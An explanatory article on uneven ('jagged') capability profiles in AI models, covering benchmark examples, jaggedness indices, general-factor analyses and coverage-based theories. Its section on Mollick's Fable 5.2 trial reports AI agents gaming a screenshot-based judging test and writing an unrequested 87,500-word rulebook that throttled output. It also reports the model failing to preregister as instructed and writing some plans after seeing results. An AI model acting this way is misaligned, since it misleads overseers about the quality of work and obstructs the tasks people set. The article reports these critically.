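# Whether data and architecture choices reduce uneven capability profiles in AI models

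## What does it mean for an AI model's abilities to be uneven?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has uneven abilities, often called jagged intelligence, when it performs at an expert level on some hard tasks but fails at others that people find easy. More precisely, a model's capability profile is its scores on a stated set of tasks, one score per task, and the profile is uneven when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. Developers can try to make the profile more even through the model's training data and design, but how much either helps is far from settled.

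A well-known pair of results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, comes from two different models, so it does not by itself show that any single model is uneven. Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, with 35 points. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, according to Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. It got 50.1% right (50.6% in the web edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*), while people got 90.1%.

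Contrasts within one model show unevenness more clearly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered over half the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, which subject experts designed to be among the hardest in their fields, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. Both figures come from Claw Times, a small news site that took the clock figure from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

Newer AI models are better at reading clocks, but one near the front of the field in mid-2026 still misread one clock face in three. In September 2025, the technologist Alek Safar launched ClockBench, which tested eleven models and five people on 180 clock faces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the models with 13.3%, while the people scored 89.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported a median error of one hour for Gemini and three minutes for the people. A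 year later, Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, found GPT-5.6 Sol Max at the top with 66.7%. According to OpenAI, the same model, at its maximum reasoning setting, came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a broad index that covers coding and scientific reasoning.

Models also make mistakes on simple questions that don't involve pictures. In February 2026, the firm Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash a car. R&D World reported that 42 of them answered "walk", which is wrong because the car has to be there too. According to an account in The Indian Express, several chatbots gave the same advice to Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, about taking his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. Opper's count comes from a single run of each model and covers only the models available that month.

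### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers can match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but have great difficulty matching the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The paradox contrasts reasoning with bodily skill, but the car-wash question requires no perception or movement, so abilities must also be uneven across tasks that consist entirely of text.

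The modern term for uneven AI abilities, a "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants worked through 18 realistic tasks that the researchers judged GPT-4 could do well, such as developing and pitching a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, in which the right answer depended on combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes. On this case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be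 correct than those without it.

The experiment used GPT-4, so its numbers are long out of date. Its design still matters because both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, and the people doing them could not reliably tell which side of the boundary a task fell on. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the experiment who teaches at the Wharton School.

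Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term "jagged intelligence" a year later, in 2024. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which".

### People are uneven too

Every person and machine is better at some tasks than others. A surgeon may be bad at chess, and almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, which a calculator does at once. Calling a model's abilities uneven therefore has to mean more than that some of its scores are higher than others.

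Karpathy contrasted AI models with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills correlate and improve together from birth to adulthood. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly writes that a person's ability at one kind of skill can often predict their ability at similar skills. We would expect someone who wins a medal at the mathematical olympiad to be able to read a clock.

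The inference often fails for models. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* includes two pairs of models in which the stronger reasoner was worse at reading clocks. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 Pro, the version meant for harder problems, scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL read 39.4% of the clocks in its "Instruct" version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

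A model's abilities have to be compared with the human pattern because tasks are only easy or hard for someone, and the people who decide which tasks to give a model expect its abilities to go together as they do in humans. Measured against a model's profile, human abilities are the uneven ones, since a person can cross a crowded room but not recite a thousand digits of pi. Unevenness is therefore a relation between two profiles, and it can be quantified by scoring a model in units of human variation, as the jaggedness index does.

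Mollick argued in April 2025 that AI models already perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some for which nobody specifically trained them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was answering the objection that uneven tools are nothing new and nobody worries about them. Users have to discover a chatbot's limits by trial because it accepts any question, while a calculator's limits are plain from its keys.

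### Uneven across tasks, inconsistent on one

A model can also give different results on the same task. On the artist Brian Moore's website, AI World Clocks, nine leading models each write new code for an analog clock every minute. Each gets the same prompt and a limit of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini & Co* (2026) describes the same model drawing a nearly perfect clock, then a complete mess a minute later, then perhaps something acceptable. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly by chance, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can diverge early and produce very different clocks.

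A model that is uneven across domains (categories of tasks or data, such as code or logic puzzles) can have the same average score as one that is inconsistent from run to run. Suppose a model reads 100 clock faces ten times each and gets half of all the readings right. It may read 50 of the faces correctly every time and the other 50 never, or it may have an even chance on each reading of every face. In the first case, a user can learn which clocks the model can't read, and asking again is useless. In the second, avoiding particular clocks won't help, but repeated attempts will sometimes succeed, which is useful if someone can recognise the right answer. Opper's single run per model could not distinguish between these cases, and an average success rate can't either. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), models that operate a computer on a person's behalf completed about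 66% of the tasks in a test called OSWorld, but that figure doesn't show whether they fail the same third of the tasks each time.

Rewording a question can make it unclear whether a model is still doing the same task. The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, regardless of their size. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variants than on the originals. The two versions are the same task for a person but may be different tasks for a model. If so, a model's score on one wording is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

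### How developers build a model, and what they put around it

Training runs in stages, and each gives the developer a separate chance to change the profile.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer collects a vast corpus of web pages, books and transcripts and decides how much of it to draw from each domain. These shares are called the data mixture. A training program then gives the model stretches of text with the next token missing. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the true next token more probable. In Mitchell's example, the model should assign a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes" after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he".

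Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, selected body of text, which might be rich in mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses example prompts with the desired answers to teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. When a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers also use human judgment as the reward, by having workers choose the best of several responses. In practice, the stages draw on mixed sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* lists public internet data, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

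A model's architecture is its design, which stays fixed during training. It includes how the model splits its input into tokens, which layers of simulated neurons it has, and how information passes between them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer, which suits sequences such as the words of a text. Whether a weakness comes from the data or the architecture affects how to fix it. More pictures of clocks should help a model that misreads clocks because it has seen too few of them, but they may help only up to a point if the design loses the exact angle of the hands before the later layers can use it.

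The harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions, also affects how capable the model appears. A model in a harness that takes a series of actions toward a goal is an agent. People often credit or blame the model for what the harness did. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games without instructions. The same model scored 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other condensed a long history so the model could continue from it. OpenAI put the average human tester at about 48%, so most of the model's apparent gap to people came from the software. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is simple.

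### Where the newest models fall short

Some earlier weaknesses are shrinking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve, although their geometric reasoning was still at about the level of young children's.

Mollick published *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026 after early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and calls the model "almost" that, or "Jagged AGI". He argues that the jaggedness is now in taste and judgment rather than in simple errors or invented facts.

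He asked the model for an enjoyable recreation of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Each fix took minutes once he complained, but the model had not identified any of the problems itself. He also asked for an original research paper in his own field, entrepreneurship. On a first read, he judged it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

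凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, describes the largest case, in which a team of agents built three-dimensional scenes in code. The agents made 328 scenes in two days, but the quality was mixed and themes were repeated, so Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. They turned "polish" into a test in which a panel of AI judges had to prefer the new version of a scene to the old one, based on twelve fixed screenshots. Teams began to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and within twelve days a handbook that nobody had requested had grown to 204 sections and some 87,500 words. Output fell from hundreds of scenes a day to about a dozen, then recovered to more than 30 after Mollick had a second team of agents review the whole process from outside.

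Mollick concedes that human organisations do this too, and by the definition above, a weakness that people share is not a sign of unevenness. More strangely, almost every project had critics, checkers or judges, but none of them assessed whether the work had become too long or dull. An expert who could write the paper would normally also know that 182 pages is too long.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one user's experience with one model, and Mollick acknowledges that his vague instruction started the handbook. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it. Some of the failures also weren't matters of taste. The model plainly failed to follow Mollick's instruction to preregister its study, which means putting its hypothesis and methods on record before seeing results. It kept the plans inside the project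 and wrote some of them after earlier results were in.

Tests of newer models on practical work also support Mollick's view, with some complications. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents prepare tax work from client records and must spot issues the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. However, a pass requires 95% of the grading points, so a nearly complete return counts as a failure, and Surge AI is a vendor testing on its own benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of capabilities. A model can lead that index by outperforming other models and still be well behind a competent colleague.

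## How is unevenness measured, and is it shrinking?

Percentages on different tests can't show how uneven a model is, because the tests differ in difficulty. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question school contest. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In the human data that researchers at Google DeepMind used, people averaged 6.24 correct answers on AIME (42%) and 64.2% on the puzzles. A model that scored 64% on both would be average at the puzzles and well above average at the contest. Guessing distorts the comparison further, since random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question.

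One remedy is to estimate how hard each test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that predicts scores from each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, both placed on one scale. Epoch AI applies this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. The same gain in ability adds more points where the curve is steep than where it is shallow.

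The units of such an index still depend on the statistician's assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index also gives each model a single number, so it measures overall level and leaves out the model's profile.

### The jaggedness index

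*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring each score against the spread of human scores.

The first step in measuring unevenness is to choose the tasks, which can be done in at least three ways. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten to twenty entries, but a strong score on one of them may not carry over to real work. Practical skills mean more to users, but there are too many to test (one European catalogue lists about 14,000). The tasks people give to deployed models may matter most to policymakers, but those tasks change with the economy, so any measure built on them lags behind the changes.

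The second step is to choose a group of people for comparison, either ordinary adults or experts. The researcher then converts the model's score on each task *i* into a clipped z-score:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation, which measures how far people's scores typically lie from their average. The fraction is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. The max and min cut it off at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't outweigh the rest.

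The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

The index is 0 if a model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. It can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tasks. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. The last row of the table below applies their formulas and human data to a model with full marks on both tests. This row is not in their paper.

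| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than most human experts at the mathematics but worse than the average person at the puzzles. Its successor improved slightly at the mathematics and greatly at the puzzles, so the index fell by about 0.6, meaning that Gemini became more even by this measure.

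### Why full marks lower the index

The index was almost certain to fall for any model that kept improving. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain only 0.51 standard deviations on AIME before reaching full marks, but 2.59 on the puzzles. Any model with full marks on both tests gets an index of 0.47, even if it would do very well on harder mathematics and very badly on harder puzzles. A saturated test, one on which the best models have nearly full marks, therefore lowers the index whatever the model's true profile.

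Clipping has the same effect on superhuman scores. If a model is ten standard deviations above people on half the tasks and four above them on the other half, its index is 3 without clipping. With C set to 3, every score becomes 3 and the index is 0. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest setting it at the level of the best 1% or 0.1% of people. They also mention the median absolute deviation, but this measure of spread barely changes with a few extreme scores, which a measure of unevenness should detect.

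Faulty questions make it harder to tell when a model has reached a benchmark's ceiling. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model that solves every valid question may still score below 100%, and the shortfall would look like a weakness.

The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The worked example uses a group of experts as the baseline for mathematics but the human average for puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in that subject. The index would then still fall, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, but both models would look considerably more uneven than they do in the worked example.

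Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring actual models to later research. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (May 2026) still describes the systematic study of unevenness as at an early stage. It also lists forms of unevenness that a single index would miss. For example, on some tasks a model becomes less accurate when it uses more computation, so its profile can change with the reasoning setting.

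### Profiles based on human psychology

A capability profile needs more than two tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematical ability, working memory and visual processing. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together.

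Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in all of them would score 100%. The human profile is flat by definition, so any spread in a model's scores is a departure from it. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience.

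Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, because a high total can hide a disabling weakness. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Their method also has limits. People grade the tasks by hand and may disagree, the equal weights are one choice among many, and a model can't score more than 10 points in a domain, however superhuman it is.

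Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the domains up at all, since a sum lets strength in one make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average of the n domain scores with a generalised mean, in which an exponent p controls how much the weak domains count:

Mₚ = ( (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

At p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average of the domain scores. Lowering p gives low scores more weight. The result is the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

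These scores depend heavily on how one treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 1%, with its other domain scores unchanged, would increase its geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, though few people would notice the difference in memory.

Fourati points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles above, are 10% to 18%, much closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. But there is no particular reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match. Fourati also applies the measure to 17 benchmarks and finds that models with similar averages differ sharply on it. The benchmark scores are raw percentages, so a low one may reflect a hard test rather than a weak model.

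Different measures of unevenness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two profiles. Except for the averages and Fourati's scores, the figures in this table were calculated from the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Did the profile become more even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across domains | 27% | 57% | Does not measure spread |
| Standard deviation across domains, in points out of 10 | 2.7 | 3.1 | No |
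| Gap between best and worst domain | 8 | 10 | No |
| Worst domain | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Domains with a score of zero | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Fourati's score as a share of the average | 26% | 42% | Yes |

GPT-4's scores were close together because it was poor at most things. GPT-5 improved greatly in some domains and not at all in others, so the difference between its best and worst scores was larger, even though it scored above zero in most of the domains where GPT-4 had scored zero. Someone who needs a model without disabling gaps would call GPT-5 more even, but anyone who judges what a model can do from its best performances has more reason to worry about GPT-5 because of that larger difference.

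### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Another approach measures how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains the pattern. Researchers now apply the same analysis to AI models. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variation between rows. This sum is called the general factor, and in people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

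In models, it usually accounts for more:

- Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put it at 65.6% across 12 tests.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.
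- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, using only benchmarks created since 2023.

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the 2023 study had only 29 models, and its comprehension factor rose strongly with model size. Such conflicts between analyses suggest, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, that the samples of tests don't yet meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, which needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

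Models' scores correlate more strongly than people's, but this doesn't show that models are more even. The analysis compares models with one another, whereas unevenness is a comparison with people. If every model scored 40 points lower at reading clocks than a person of similar general ability, the correlation between clock reading and everything else would be the same as without the deficit. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a very uneven profile that all models share.

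Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 between categories. But Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks with few scores spread over many years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

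Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The share fell to 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark. A large common factor remains, but part of the original figure is due only to newer models being better.

The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure as evidence that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing. If so, a model could score evenly on ten of them and still have a serious weakness that none of them tests.

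After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, which it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at using a computer to carry out long tasks, but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the bottom. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

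Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores but differ in whether a developer can expect gaps to close by themselves. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want many abilities and developers pay for them all.

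Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though such training might also improve other abilities. To test which explanation is right, Epoch AI suggests a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

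### Is the spread shrinking?

The best models became more capable in 2025 and 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the leading score rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 in March 2023. Unevenness could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same as these overall scores rose.

There is little evidence about the spread itself. The fall in Gemini's index is based on two tests, one of which is nearly saturated. The ten-domain comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 is broader, but it ends in 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no later model on the project's website.

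The only longer series, from Krakauer, suggests that models have grown less alike. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 80% for the next seven models, and to 64% for four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as the beginning of specialisation, with some models excelling at long chains of reasoning and others at recall.

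Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't support much of a conclusion. They can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer also notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this analysis as leading models approach its ceiling. Scores near a ceiling differ mostly by chance, which could lower the correlations among the newest models even if they haven't become more specialised. When Krakauer instead added models to the analysis one at a time, the first factor's share of the variation on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

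Krakauer's other evidence for hidden specialisation is also weaker than it looks. With the general factor removed, seven of the ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. That alone forces an average correlation of around −0.25. The pairings are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

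Individual weak spots, such as clock reading, have shrunk, sometimes quickly. But Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make these cases a biased sample. A weakness that is well known for this reason has little room to get worse, and developers have a reason to fix it. Researchers also replace tests that models have mastered with new ones that models fail. Tracking only the old tests would make unevenness appear to shrink, while tracking only the newest would make it appear permanent. Measuring the trend fairly would require testing every generation of models on the same broad set of tasks, hard enough that no model comes near full marks, and comparing the results with the same group of people.

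Morris and colleagues nevertheless expect unevenness to last, calling it a structural property of current architectures and of making models ever larger. As evidence, they cite work on abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, and a 2013 finding that neural networks have blind spots. Both show that networks can behave in surprising ways, but neither compares a model's profile with the human one. Morris and colleagues also cite researchers who think the sudden abilities are an artefact of how the tests are scored. The one trend they calculate themselves, for the two Gemini models, is towards evenness.

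They suggest that more or different pretraining data might make a profile more even, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might make it less even, but they haven't tested either idea. They also concede that unevenness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at, without a developer having to find and fix each gap.

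## Why does training produce strong and weak spots?

Outsiders rarely know everything that went into a leading model, so they can seldom trace its failures to its training. With a small model, a researcher can know every training example and watch strong and weak spots form.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, taught a small language model the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence using 17 symbols: the fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and each later symbol names the tile that moves into the empty square. An ordinary algorithm produced the training sentences by solving a million random boards. The model was a GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT,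 and it learned only by predicting the next symbol in these sentences.

Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 random boards that weren't in the training data. It played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996, solved two another way and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

But the model failed on a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

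Random boards almost never start near the solution. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer, so a million random boards will probably include none that easy. The training data therefore had poor coverage of easy boards. Coverage is how much of a domain, or of the possible inputs to a task, the data contains.

The gap in the training data was narrow. Every training sentence ends with a move from an almost solved board to a solved one, followed by a full stop. The model therefore had a million examples of the right last move, but always at the end of a long solution and never straight after the 16 symbols for the starting board. A person would see the same position in both cases, but for the model they were different inputs, and it had examples of only the first.

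This model's average score is almost perfect. Its weakness still matters because people don't choose boards at random, and someone testing whether a player understands the puzzle might well start with an easy board.

Some evidence suggests a similar effect in full-size models. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training stopped, but much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that the earlier questions were in the training data. If so, part of GPT-4's strength on those questions was memory, which makes this an extreme case of the effect.

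Adding easy boards to the training data would be the obvious way to repair the puzzle model, but repairing a known gap gives little information about unknown ones. The online post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes this argument about large models. It says AI companies might fix the failures it lists as soon as they read about them, and argues that later success on those tasks would be no evidence of general ability. But if a model succeeds without having trained on the tasks, its success is some evidence of general ability.

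### Why gaps remain as the data grows

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of coverage. It places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks next to each other. The AI model has the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. Gans assumes that the correct answer varies randomly along the line (Brownian motion), so an estimate is less reliable the further the task is from a known point.

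For a task at distance *d* from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error of the best possible estimate is

σ² = d(X − d) / X

In a gap of length X, the error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it reaches X/4. The average error across the gap is X/6, so the model does worse in long gaps than in short ones.

The known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of line, so the average gap is 1/λ long. One might expect an average error of 1/(6λ), but that is only half the true figure. Long gaps take up more of the line than short ones, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into a long gap. The average length of the gap around a random task is the average of X² divided by the average of X:

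(2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

A user therefore meets an average error of 1/(3λ). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who crosses the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long spans. Weighted by distance, the average span is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If an average of up to 6 metres were safe, an engineer who averaged the spans would approve the bridge, but a person would be right to refuse to cross it because the average weighted by distance is above the limit.

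The factor of two is not an estimate for real AI models, because no actual benchmark counts every gap exactly once. A benchmark whose questions resembled users' tasks would measure the error that users encounter. But if test questions came mostly from areas that the training data covers well, a model would look more reliable than it is in use.

Gans proves that an extra known point never makes the estimate worse for any task, and doubling λ halves the average error. But the relative differences remain. With twice as many supports, the spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones. The standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average, whatever λ is. Similarly, Gans's formulas imply that the standard deviation of the error across tasks is about 0.89 times the average error, whatever λ is.

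In this theory, whether adding known points reduces unevenness therefore depends on how unevenness is measured. Four times as many known points would cut both the average error and its standard deviation to a quarter. The jaggedness index would tend to fall, because it measures absolute spread in human standard deviations. A user who can tolerate errors up to a fixed size would see fewer failures. But a user who adjusts to the model's new average would be surprised as often as before, because the worst errors would be just as large relative to the typical one.

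The spacing of the points matters as well as their number. If the same number of points were evenly spaced, every gap would be 1/λ long and the average error would be 1/(6λ), the same as with twice as many points at random. The standard deviation of the error would also fall, from 0.89 to about 0.45 times the average. In this theory, then, choosing data well makes a model more even in a way that adding similar data does not. In practice, developers can't lay out all tasks on a line, so they can't easily tell where the long gaps are.

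For the puzzle model, the choice of data should matter more than the amount. A developer drawing boards at random would need about three billion to get a thousand within 20 moves of the solution. A simple program could generate a thousand such boards in moments. Gans notes that, in practice, coverage varies from one region of tasks to another, which leaves some regions hard even for a very large model.

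Users would also benefit from knowing where the gaps are. A model with too high an average error to trust everywhere can still be useful if they rely on it only near the known points. To do that, they need a signal of how reliable each answer is, and the puzzle model's stated probabilities would have been a bad one.

Gans's theory is not fitted to any real model, and two of its assumptions limit what it can explain. It assumes that correct answers wander at random, which leaves no rule to learn, whereas the 15 puzzle has rules that apply equally to every board. It also assumes that extra data never hurts, so it can't describe a model that gets worse at one task while it trains on another.

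### Failures that coverage doesn't explain

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies a task that does have a rule and has few enough boards to check them all. Each board has four records, and each record puts a weight in one of five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The next board has a one-half chance of a high total in its first slot when the switch is on, and a one-quarter chance when it is off.

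Small networks with about 40,000 weights each had to predict these odds from the records. Their training didn't include the totals or the position of the switch, so they had to infer whatever they needed.

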